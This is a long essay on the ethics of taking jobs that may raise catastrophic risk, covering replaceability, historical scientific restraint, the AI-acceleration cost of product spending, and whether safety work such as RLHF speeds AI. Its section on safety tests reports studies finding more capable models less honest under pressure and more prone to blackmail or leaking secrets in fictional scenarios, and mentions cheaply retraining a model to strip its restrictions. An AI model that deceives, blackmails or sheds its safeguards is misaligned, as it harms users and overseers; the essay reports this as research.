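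The usual excuse for taking a harmful job is that the employer could easily have found someone else. This considers only the case where the displaced candidate goes on to do harmless work. Even then, the person who takes the job does some harm, because employers try to pick the candidate who will do the most for them. If the displaced candidate does the same work for another employer, the person who takes the job is responsible for the full harm. To choose between two jobs, a person has to do this calculation for both.

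80,000 Hours helped to popularise this kind of reasoning about careers. It sometimes presented people's direct effects as close to zero, and used that as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He wrote that the argument shows a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a very large harm is still a large harm. The employer might also fail to find anyone else at the same salary, and many organisations say that the next-best candidate is much worse.

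Economics gives a rough idea of how much of the work would disappear. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many extra jobs exist in a field after one more person joins it. In a simple model of supply and demand, the newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave. The field gains between zero and one job overall.

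The number of workers a field gains when one more person joins is close to zero where rules fix the number of places, as with medical training in Britain. It is probably under a half in banking and consulting, whose workers can easily move to other industries, and between a half and one in charities, whose workers badly want to be there. For a very specialised employer that struggles to find suitable people, it is close to one. These estimates come from theory, because economists have few good measurements for single fields. They suggest that scarce specialists, whose skills matter most to a dangerous project, have the least reason to assume that someone else would take their place. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes a similar point about AI companies, whose high salaries suggest a shortage of skilled people.

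The displaced person's new work may also be worth less to the newcomer than the formula suggests. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that displaced people follow their own priorities. Someone who takes a pandemic researcher's job may free that researcher to study something the newcomer considers unimportant.

There is also a moral objection that doesn't depend on the numbers. Many moral theories hold that people must not do serious harm themselves, even if someone else would do it otherwise. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman would have shot them a moment later. A person who cares only about consequences might reply that the victim is no worse off, but 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* gives such a person other reasons to refuse harmful work. It can damage a person's character and reputation, and it makes the same work look more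 acceptable to others. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do in return, especially if they are well paid.

But the hitman case is much clearer than most career choices. The engineer who makes DNA cheaper harms nobody directly, and any disaster would require a stranger to misuse the product. 80,000 Hours points out that every job does some harm, and treats harm as easier to justify when it is an unintended side effect than when it is a deliberate means to an end. The objection is therefore strongest against work whose products do serious harm when used as intended. When the work only adds a small chance of catastrophe, the argument depends mostly on the size of that chance.

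### Scientists who held back

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and handed his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Early in 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish their measurements of the neutrons released. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's group refused and published in March and April, and the American groups then published too. By the end of April, German physicists had told their government that uranium might have military uses.

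Szilard's first attempt therefore gained a few weeks at most. Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American physicists and journals agreed to hold back papers on fission. One of these papers reported a finding by Szilard and Fermi's team that very pure graphite could help to sustain a chain reaction. A German measurement soon afterwards wrongly suggested that graphite was unsuitable, and German researchers relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them down. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

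In the summer of 1939, Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. He wanted to keep Germany from building one first, not to prevent the bomb altogether.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared a German one. He left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building it. The project employed more than 100,000 people and tested a bomb about seven months later, so his departure probably did not change the test date. He had also agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, which made it hard for anyone to follow his example.

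Rotblat's choice mattered more for what he did afterwards. He turned to medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament from 1957. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Some of his colleagues who stayed until the end also campaigned against nuclear weapons, and he might have done the same, but leaving gave him unusual authority.

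The biologists who stopped working towards mirror bacteria acted much earlier. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread among people, animals and plants. It might also have few predators.

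Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was among the researchers who gave up the goal of building a mirror cell after studying the danger. In December 2024, she and 37 other scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

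Scientists and officials discussed the question at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Participants widely agreed that nobody should create a living mirror cell, though the recommendations are not binding. Scientists disagreed about research that stops short of that, especially on a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could help chemists make drugs that last longer in the body, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

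This refusal had better prospects than Szilard's because only a few laboratories could make progress towards a mirror cell, and none was close. A living mirror cell also promised little profit, since chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without one. The refusal therefore doesn't disprove the claim that people will always build a technology with a decisive advantage. But a technology can be catastrophic without giving anyone such an advantage, and then a few specialists may be able to keep it from being built for a long time. A single laboratory could still defeat the agreement on mirror life, as a single group in Paris defeated Szilard's plan in 1939, but the agreement's supporters probably have years to talk that laboratory out of it.

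## Is ordinary product work roughly neutral?

Many more people write payroll software, run online shops or sell bicycles than will ever face a choice like the one the mirror-life biologists faced. People in these jobs who worry about catastrophe often assume that their work is neutral, in that it helps customers and pays the rent but leaves humanity's long-term prospects much as they were.

Ordinary product work is almost never neutral in the strict sense of having no effect on the chance of a catastrophe, because every business hires people, buys computers and makes somebody richer.

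A weaker claim is that the effect is negligible, meaning too small to matter compared with the person's other options. Suppose selling bicycles raises the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a trillion, and the seller could instead monitor new diseases and lower it by one in a million. The added risk from the bicycles is about a millionth of the difference in risk between the two jobs. The seller may be giving up a chance to do a great deal of good, but the harm from the bicycles is too small to be a reason to switch.

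People also call a project neutral when they can't tell whether its effect is good or bad. Such a project could still be one of the best or worst things they could work on, so learning more about it might be very valuable.

### Not knowing whether the effect is good or bad

Nobody knows the distant effects of ordinary actions. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. The helper and the woman both get home slightly later and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. That child and its descendants will act differently from the people who would otherwise have existed.

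These effects don't fade with time, and they probably don't cancel out. If each later effect is equally likely to be good or bad by the same amount, the total will typically be about ten times as far from zero when there are a hundred times as many effects. So nobody can know whether helping the woman turned out for the best.

Greaves thinks this should not trouble anyone deciding whether to help. For every way that helping could lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible way that not helping could. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they cancel out in the expected value and only the foreseeable effects remain. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

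The philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on treating possibilities as equally likely whenever the evidence doesn't favour one over another, which can lead to contradictions. If all we know about a book is that its cover has one colour, the probability of red is one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, but that medicine and science could not do without some version of it. In the case of the old woman, it is clear which stories match.

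Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is malaria nets, which save children and so probably make the population larger. Some serious arguments imply that a larger population is good, and others that it is bad. Since these arguments aren't symmetrical, we can't simply assume that good and bad effects are equally likely.

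Most side effects of selling bicycles are of the simple kind. Selling an application that runs on an AI company's model is closer to the malaria case. The seller's payments for the model help that company build stronger ones, but the business may also employ engineers who would otherwise have built them, and its founder may later fund safety research.

Greaves tentatively explores the idea that people in such cases should hold a set of probability assignments instead of one best guess. Suppose that launching the application is worth +3 on one reasonable assignment and −2 on another, compared with not launching it. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every assignment, so the founder may launch or not. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative is better on any assignment. It forbids both launching and not launching, so it doesn't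 help the founder choose.

The founder may be right to settle on one best guess and act on it, as a sceptic would advise, but new information could change some guesses much more easily than others. The founder could learn quite a lot in a week about where the company's money and staff would go, whereas nobody could learn anything useful about which children an old woman's walk home will affect.

### What a customer's payment adds

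A product's effect on AI depends mainly on how closely the two are connected. Payments systems and farm software have little direct link to any dangerous technology. Other applications run on AI models bought from a supplier. Frontier AI companies also sell products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, people debating AI start-ups online used the example of an app that counts calories from photographs of meals. The app's maker would only write instructions for a model that someone else had trained. Several people therefore wanted to distinguish AI product companies from AI capabilities companies, which advance the state of the art. Their critics replied that product companies pay capabilities companies.

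In *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, MichaelDickens (2025) estimated the harm done by paying for a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. He measured the harm by how much a customer would have to give to AI safety charities to cancel it, and left open whether cancelling harm in this way is morally acceptable.

MichaelDickens started from the value investors put on a company. If an AI company is like a typical start-up, an extra dollar of revenue adds about $7 to its valuation. Companies tend to raise 5 to 20 per cent of their valuation from investors, and then spend it. Dividing this extra spending by the industry's total gives the customer's share of the harm. He guessed that the industry would spend $66 billion in 2026.

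The last step needs the cost of cancelling all the harm the industry does. He assumed that people working on AI safety spend $30 million to $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. That gives a range from $300 million to $10 billion:

donation per dollar = 7 × (5 to 20%) ÷ $66 billion × ($300 million to $10 billion)

His median answer was 6 cents for each dollar spent on a subscription, but his mean was 87 cents. The mean is so much higher because the harm in his model can't fall below zero but could be enormous. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the right donation is 6 cents and a 2% chance that it is $40. The median is then 6 cents, but the mean is 86 cents, nearly all of it from the 2% chance of $40.

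The midpoints of MichaelDickens's ranges give about 7 cents, close to his median. The top of both ranges gives 21 cents if a dollar of revenue adds $7 of valuation. Getting above 87 cents also requires a much higher multiple. Investors valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue in September 2025, which would raise the answer to $1.09. The mean is the relevant figure for people who care about expected harm, but it depends on the guesses with the least evidence. MichaelDickens says he has no clue what it would cost to offset the industry's harm.

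The first part of his calculation is useful even without that last guess. Suppose a start-up pays $2 million a year to the companies whose models it uses. That adds $14 million to their valuations. If they raise and spend 10 per cent of that, their spending rises by $1.4 million, which is about 0.002 per cent of $66 billion. If progress in AI were proportional to spending, the start-up would bring forward each later advance by 0.002 per cent of a year, or 11 minutes.

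One person's subscription at $20 a month would bring AI forward by less than a tenth of a second. But OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). If they all paid that much, then by the same calculation they would bring AI forward by 46 days.

### The same sum with actual spending

The guess of $66 billion was far too low. Anthropic's expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $34.5 billion (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). About half of that came in the third quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

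OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the previous quarter (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)). Its operating losses were $10.9 billion in the third quarter and $10.1 billion in the second, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). So OpenAI must have spent about $21 billion in the third quarter and $17 billion in the second. If both companies spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, they will have spent at least $110 billion over the year, without counting OpenAI's first quarter or any other company.

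The multiple of 7 was also too low. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* put Anthropic's valuation at 19 to 22 times its annualised revenue. The guess about fundraising was more accurate. Figures in *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, show that Anthropic raised 7 or 8 per cent of its valuation in each of three rounds between September 2025 and May 2026.

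But Anthropic has not yet needed most of that money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and its revenue had covered nearly all its expenses that year. It may be more realistic to assume that Anthropic simply spends what a customer pays it.

| How the start-up's $2 million affects spending | Added spending | Total spending it is compared with | Progress brought forward by |
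|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses (7 times revenue, 10% raised) | $1.4 million | $66 billion | 11 minutes |
| Original guesses, actual spending by two companies | $1.4 million | $110 billion | 7 minutes |
| 20 times revenue, 7% raised | $2.8 million | $110 billion | 13 minutes |
| Supplier spends exactly what the start-up pays | $2 million | $110 billion | 10 minutes |
| Original guesses, capital spending by four large technology companies | $1.4 million | $730 billion | 1 minute |

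The last row uses a forecast from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. That total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, so the row probably understates the start-up's share.

All these results assume that a 1 per cent rise in spending produces 1 per cent more progress, which is probably too much. If doubling the pace took ten times the spending, the original 11 minutes would shrink to about three. Some of the start-up's $2 million also pays only for the electricity and machines that answer its users' questions.

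But dividing by a larger total can be misleading. When the industry spends more, each customer's share of the year's progress gets smaller, but the total progress may be larger. Seven minutes of progress in a fast year could bring as much change as eleven minutes in a slow one. The calculation also leaves out every effect a product has on AI except through the supplier's budget.

### Chips and competition

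AI products need chips, which are scarce. A chip can't train a new model while it is being used to check a customer's contract. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion worth of computing power on short-term agreements, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. People who use AI products could therefore be slowing capabilities work slightly by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. Someone suggested this in 2023, but admitted the argument was rather convoluted.

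The claim that ordinary product work is roughly neutral seems plausible over a few months. Over several years, customer demand leads companies to build more computing capacity. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing, half of it due by the end of 2030. A company would do that only if it expected customers to pay for it, and if fewer customers come than expected, it can use the machines to train models.

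Competition between products could matter more than any single bill. One argument against AI start-ups in 2023 was that almost anyone can start one, so they would compete by using the strongest model available, which would push suppliers to build stronger ones. Someone replied that a monopoly would not necessarily be safer, because it can also invest heavily in technology, as AT&T did through Bell Labs.

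Customers now seem to behave as the critics expected. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which model is best. If the start-up moves its $2 million from one supplier to the other, its total spending stays the same, but both suppliers learn that they need the best model to keep such customers.

A start-up can weaken this pressure by choosing the cheapest model that does the job, or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. That sends less money to Anthropic and OpenAI, but adapting a model to write better code is much closer to capabilities work than using one to count calories.

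Low profits have not stopped AI companies from spending on stronger models, because investors pay for the difference. Defenders of AI products had expected competition to eliminate suppliers' profits, leaving little money for stronger models. Prices have fallen, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue that quarter, and The Straits Times reports that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

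A few products also attract investors to the whole field. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was hard to steer until the company trained versions to follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT. Without that work, far fewer people would have used language models, and interest in improving them would probably have grown more slowly. The first product to show that AI can do a well-paid job might also draw investment to the field, even if its maker never trains a model, but another calorie counter will not.

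### Research tools and staff

Software that helps people program, run experiments, search papers or manage large amounts of data affects AI research even if no money goes to an AI company. Some founders defend selling these tools by pointing out that people who work on AI safety use them too. But a tool that speeds everyone up equally mostly makes the same things happen sooner. Someone in the 2023 debate asked founders who used this defence whether they would refuse to sell to everyone else, and whether their investors would let them.

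The size of the effect depends on how much of the researchers' time the tool saves. Payroll software may save an AI company's accountants some time, but it will save its researchers almost none. A system that writes and runs the researchers' experiments could save them weeks. Both products might come from companies that train no models, and they may look equally harmless in an advertisement.

Product companies also compete with frontier AI companies for staff. The critics in 2023 imagined a chain in which a founder takes the calorie-counting idea, so the person who would have had it builds a fitness coach instead. The person who would have built the fitness coach then builds an AI manager, and the person who would have built that becomes a senior scientist at OpenAI. The reply was that people don't change their plans so quickly, and that the founder's rival would more likely build a calorie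 counter anyway, fail after six months and return to ordinary programming.

Someone displaced from a product job could move into either capabilities work or safety research. But as critics point out, capabilities work pays better, so it is a more likely second choice for an ambitious engineer.

A start-up can also hire people away from capabilities work. Suppose one of its engineers would otherwise have joined a frontier AI company for $1 million a year. The AI company presumably thought the engineer was worth at least $1 million, so losing them could cancel up to half the benefit it gets from the start-up's $2 million. The real figure would be lower, since the company will hire someone else. And if the start-up is later sold to a frontier AI company, as Astral was, the whole team may end up there.

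### Money and skill for later

Many people take ordinary jobs because they plan to use their income or experience to reduce risk later. In 2023, some argued that starting an AI company was the best way to get rich and that the world would be better off if people who worried about AI had money. Others answered that money and power change people, and that there might not be enough time to make a fortune and then spend it well.

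AI companies have made a lot of money available for charity. Anthropic recorded a charge of about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for matching its employees' donations. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would equal MichaelDickens's upper estimate of the field's yearly spending, $100 million. But the money comes from selling frontier AI, which contributes to the harm the donations might help to reduce.

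A bicycle company's owner probably affects catastrophic risk far more through how they use the profits than through the bicycles they sell. The same may be true of the founder of a small AI start-up. On MichaelDickens's median figure, donating $120,000 a year would cancel the harm from the start-up's $2 million bill, and a successful founder might be able to give that much. On his mean figure, it would take $1.74 million, which few founders could afford.

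The skills people learn from product work are harder to value. Someone who learns to build AI products might later make a good tool for checking DNA orders or finding flaws in software, but the skills only help in this way if that person eventually changes jobs. People in these debates have generally considered product work a more acceptable way to learn such skills than capabilities work, because it teaches much the same things without making the underlying models stronger.

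### How far the claim holds

Some people reject the idea of neutral work. They argue that advanced AI will probably turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, and that it will change whatever a person cares about, so nobody can be "AI neutral". They conclude that most people who want to improve the long-term future should work on AI.

Even if the stakes are as high as they say, not every product has a large effect on AI. A bicycle shop has almost none. The argument makes more sense as a point about what people give up. Someone who could have done excellent safety research gives up that opportunity by selling bicycles. But AI work need not be the only good alternative. One critic pointed out that a nuclear war could come before advanced AI, and someone well suited to preventing one might do more good by working on that.

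Products with little link to risky technology are mostly neutral, in the sense that their effect on catastrophic risk is negligible. The main exception now comes from what companies buy, so a company's spending on AI can be a better guide to its effect than its description of its product. According to Sacra, about 40 million smaller customers provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. On the original guesses, a farm software company that spends $20,000 a year on AI coding tools would bring AI forward by about seven seconds. A large payments company that spends $50 million would bring it forward by more than four and a half hours, or 25 times as much as the AI start-up.

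For applications that run on bought models, even an eleven-minute speedup could matter, depending on how much harm or good advanced AI would do. If having advanced AI a year sooner would raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, that would mean 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, or about 1,700 for eleven minutes. If advanced AI would instead be safe and prevent all the roughly 60 million deaths that happen each year, having it eleven minutes sooner would save about 1,300 lives.

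Both suppositions are extreme, and one start-up's true effect is probably much smaller. But they show why a small effect on timing can still have a large effect on people, and why its direction is so hard to judge.

It seems reasonable to treat a typical application of this kind as close to neutral, because its founder can probably do more good or harm through other choices, such as whom to hire, which supplier to pay and whether to sell the company. Several people in the later debates reached roughly the same conclusion. They thought that nearly all start-ups were fine, including those that make pictures or music with AI, and that the harmful ones were the few that try to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. An application that does researchers' work belongs with those few, even if it runs entirely on someone else's model.

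The claim fails for products sold by frontier AI companies, at least if it means that these products have a negligible effect. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. An employee whose improvement to Claude raised that by 0.1 per cent would bring in $68 million, as much as 34 start-ups like the one above. If the company simply spent the money, AI would arrive more than five hours sooner.

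So far, spending on new models has risen along with revenue. Some people had hoped in 2023 that a profitable product would make a company more cautious, since the company would have more to lose from a disaster.

Such work could still do good. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and the company is legally required to balance this against its shareholders' interests. If Anthropic is safer than its rivals, helping it stay ahead might lower the risk. MichaelDickens considered this and thought that speeding Anthropic up was probably bad, though he wasn't confident. An employee who can't decide between these views doesn't know whether the work is good or bad, which is a reason to find out more before treating it as roughly neutral.

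## When does work meant to make AI safer also hasten the danger?

A lot of AI safety work also makes products better, so an employee who feels uneasy about improving a frontier AI company's products may not solve the problem by moving to its safety team. Alignment research, for example, tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that does this is less likely to cause an accident, but it is also more useful, so more customers pay for it and investors put more money into building its successor.

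Safety research can speed up AI even without sales. Remmelt points out in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that methods for inspecting a model can also help engineers build more useful models, and that a study of dangerous abilities a model could have may inspire someone at the same company to build them.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the first model to give answers that the second would score highly. Paul Christiano, whose doubts about the value of general progress came up earlier, worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step toward a method he hoped for, in which AI systems would help people judge future AI systems that might do things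 people can't easily judge. But most researchers he talked to then thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so somebody had to make the simple version work first.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked well enough to make chatbots marketable. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, as Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk*, and RLHF made ChatGPT much more polite. ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history and helped set off a race between AI companies.

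In 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF, arguing that it had so far mattered little to AI companies' income because training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it once it did matter. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it awkward to use, because people would underestimate what the models could do and spending would jump when they found out. He preferred that the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, since the lower figure would leave more room for a sudden increase in spending.

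He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic replied that ChatGPT alone had probably added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat window and to improvements in the underlying model. The critic guessed that the world was investing $200 billion to $500 billion a year in AI, which would make the extra $10 billion a rise of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go disproportionately to the most general kind of AI and because Google and Microsoft were now racing each other.

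Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for being aggressive towards users. Critics suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that only RLHF could have produced a chatbot fit to sell. Others blamed careless training, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that some older models without RLHF did not. Neither side could prove much without knowing how Microsoft had trained it.

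The critic also remembered Christiano saying, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect. If the critic remembered correctly, even the people who know a safety method best may not foresee its side effects.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

A cautious researcher might try to work only on problems that are separate from making AI more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that this separation is hard to judge by argument alone, so they measured it. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and combined the results into one capability score for each model, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the test results. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are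 identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
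| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three tests) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety test that has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability is no more distinct from it than another ability test would be. About half the safety tests had this problem, but the tests of bias and jailbreaks were much more distinct from general ability. A strongly negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on the safety test, though in the last row this is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology.

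The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, also rewards a model for being right, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.96. The correlation was only 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration error.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They advise researchers to work on problems that stay the same or get worse as models grow, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway.

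This is good advice, but the study compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when someone applies a particular safety method to one model. A method might improve a model's moral judgment without improving its mathematics, even if models that are better at mathematics usually have better moral judgment too. A method that has little to do with capability can also still speed up AI development. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, is largely separate from general ability, but it can help sell chatbots, because a bank may refuse to buy one that any customer can trick.

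Later studies mostly support the finding that making models more capable does not also make them safer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models under pressure would say things they knew to be false. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that among models from 2024 and 2025, those with more academic knowledge did better at practical tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44 among 21 models but only −0.16 when the researchers widened the comparison to 40, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Small samples can mislead, as when an apparent trade-off between two safety tests in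 the same study, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, vanished once the researchers had results for 18.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge differed in safety from one developer to another. Similarly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concluded that training aimed specifically at safety reduced their vulnerabilities far more than general improvement would have. Developers' work on safety therefore seems to make a difference, but it is still hard to say how much because safety tests often disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 tests and found that those meant to measure the same ability ranked models similarly, while those meant to measure the same aspect of safety often did not.

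None of these studies measured how much a safety method speeds up AI.

### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Nielsen's 2025 essay makes the more basic objection that controlling AI would not be enough to keep people safe. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give whoever used it. In his central example, a member of a doomsday cult asks such a system to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An AI company can train its own system to refuse, but armies and some open-source developers will want systems with fewer restrictions, and removing restrictions is cheap. Nielsen cites a 2023 study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining a public model to give much more help with viruses that could cause a pandemic.

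Nielsen sees alignment as only a means to safety. He compares it to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms should exercise them, but one who does nothing else will become a worse swimmer. He calls alignment work "market-supplied safety" because customers and governments want well-behaved products, so companies will always pay someone to make them. Hardly anyone pays for other safety work, such as keeping dangerous technologies from spreading. He would therefore ask whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere. He thinks many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he says he desperately hopes to be wrong.

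In online discussion of *ASI existential risk*, one reader suggested aligning AI to a principle of not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. Scientists have often foreseen such dangers early, as with mirror life, and the reader argued that a superintelligent system should be able to as well. The same reader said that AI could also attack people without any exotic weapon if it ran enough of the world's robots and infrastructure. Another argued that Nielsen's preferred defences only delay the danger, whereas a well-aligned superintelligence might protect people permanently. A third said that companies were going to race towards superintelligence anyway, and that alignment research was the only organised effort to make it friendly to humans.

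The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised the case where one AI system dominates the world. He argued that alignment would then be the goal after all, because that system's aims would decide everything. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and that the market would supply plenty of it even then.

That last claim is probably too broad. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them, and companies fix it. Customers are much less likely to notice a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm. Christiano, who agreed that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, wanted more work on rare but disastrous failures, on answers that human judges can't check, and on cases where a model seems to contain information that it leaves out of its answers. Companies have less commercial reason to fund this work. So Nielsen's argument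 is a good reason to avoid alignment work that helps sell products, but it applies less strongly to work on these problems.

He admits that his alternative also strengthens the companies, because people who work on governance and defensive technology will increasingly have to use AI themselves.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a piece of safety work lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by x and brings advanced AI forward by d days, and each of those days adds r to the chance of catastrophe. The work lowers the risk overall if

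x > d × r

People such as Christiano and his critic have made guesses about d. But nobody has measured r, and people disagree even about whether it is positive.

In 2015, Nick Beckstead tried to work out whether getting advanced AI sooner would raise or lower overall risk. His post for the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, *Differential technological development*, used a survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that advanced AI would end those other risks if it went well. Getting it a year sooner would then remove about 0.165 percentage points of risk (14 ÷ 85).

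It would also leave a year less to prepare. As an example, Beckstead supposed that another 20 years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 per cent to 2.5. Each lost year would then add 0.125 percentage points. That is less than 0.165, so on these numbers faster AI would make the world slightly safer. But he didn't put much faith in the numbers, and concluded that the overall effect was unclear. He left lost preparation out of his main model because he couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to estimate its effect.

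The table shows how many percentage points of risk a piece of safety work must remove to break even. The three columns roughly match Christiano's guess about his own work, his highest guess about ChatGPT, and his critic's highest guess. The last two rows are invented.

| Effect of getting advanced AI a year sooner | Work brings AI forward 3 days | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 points less risk (Beckstead's example) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
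| 0.125 points more risk (the same example, if AI would not end other risks) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 point more risk | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 5 points more risk | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

A safety method might lower the risk by 0.05 points but bring advanced AI forward by four weeks. If speeding up AI by a year adds 0.125 points of risk, the method removes about five times as much risk as it adds. If a year's speed-up adds 1 point, the method adds more risk than it removes. In Beckstead's example, the speed-up itself would help, so the method would be worth using even if it did nothing for safety.

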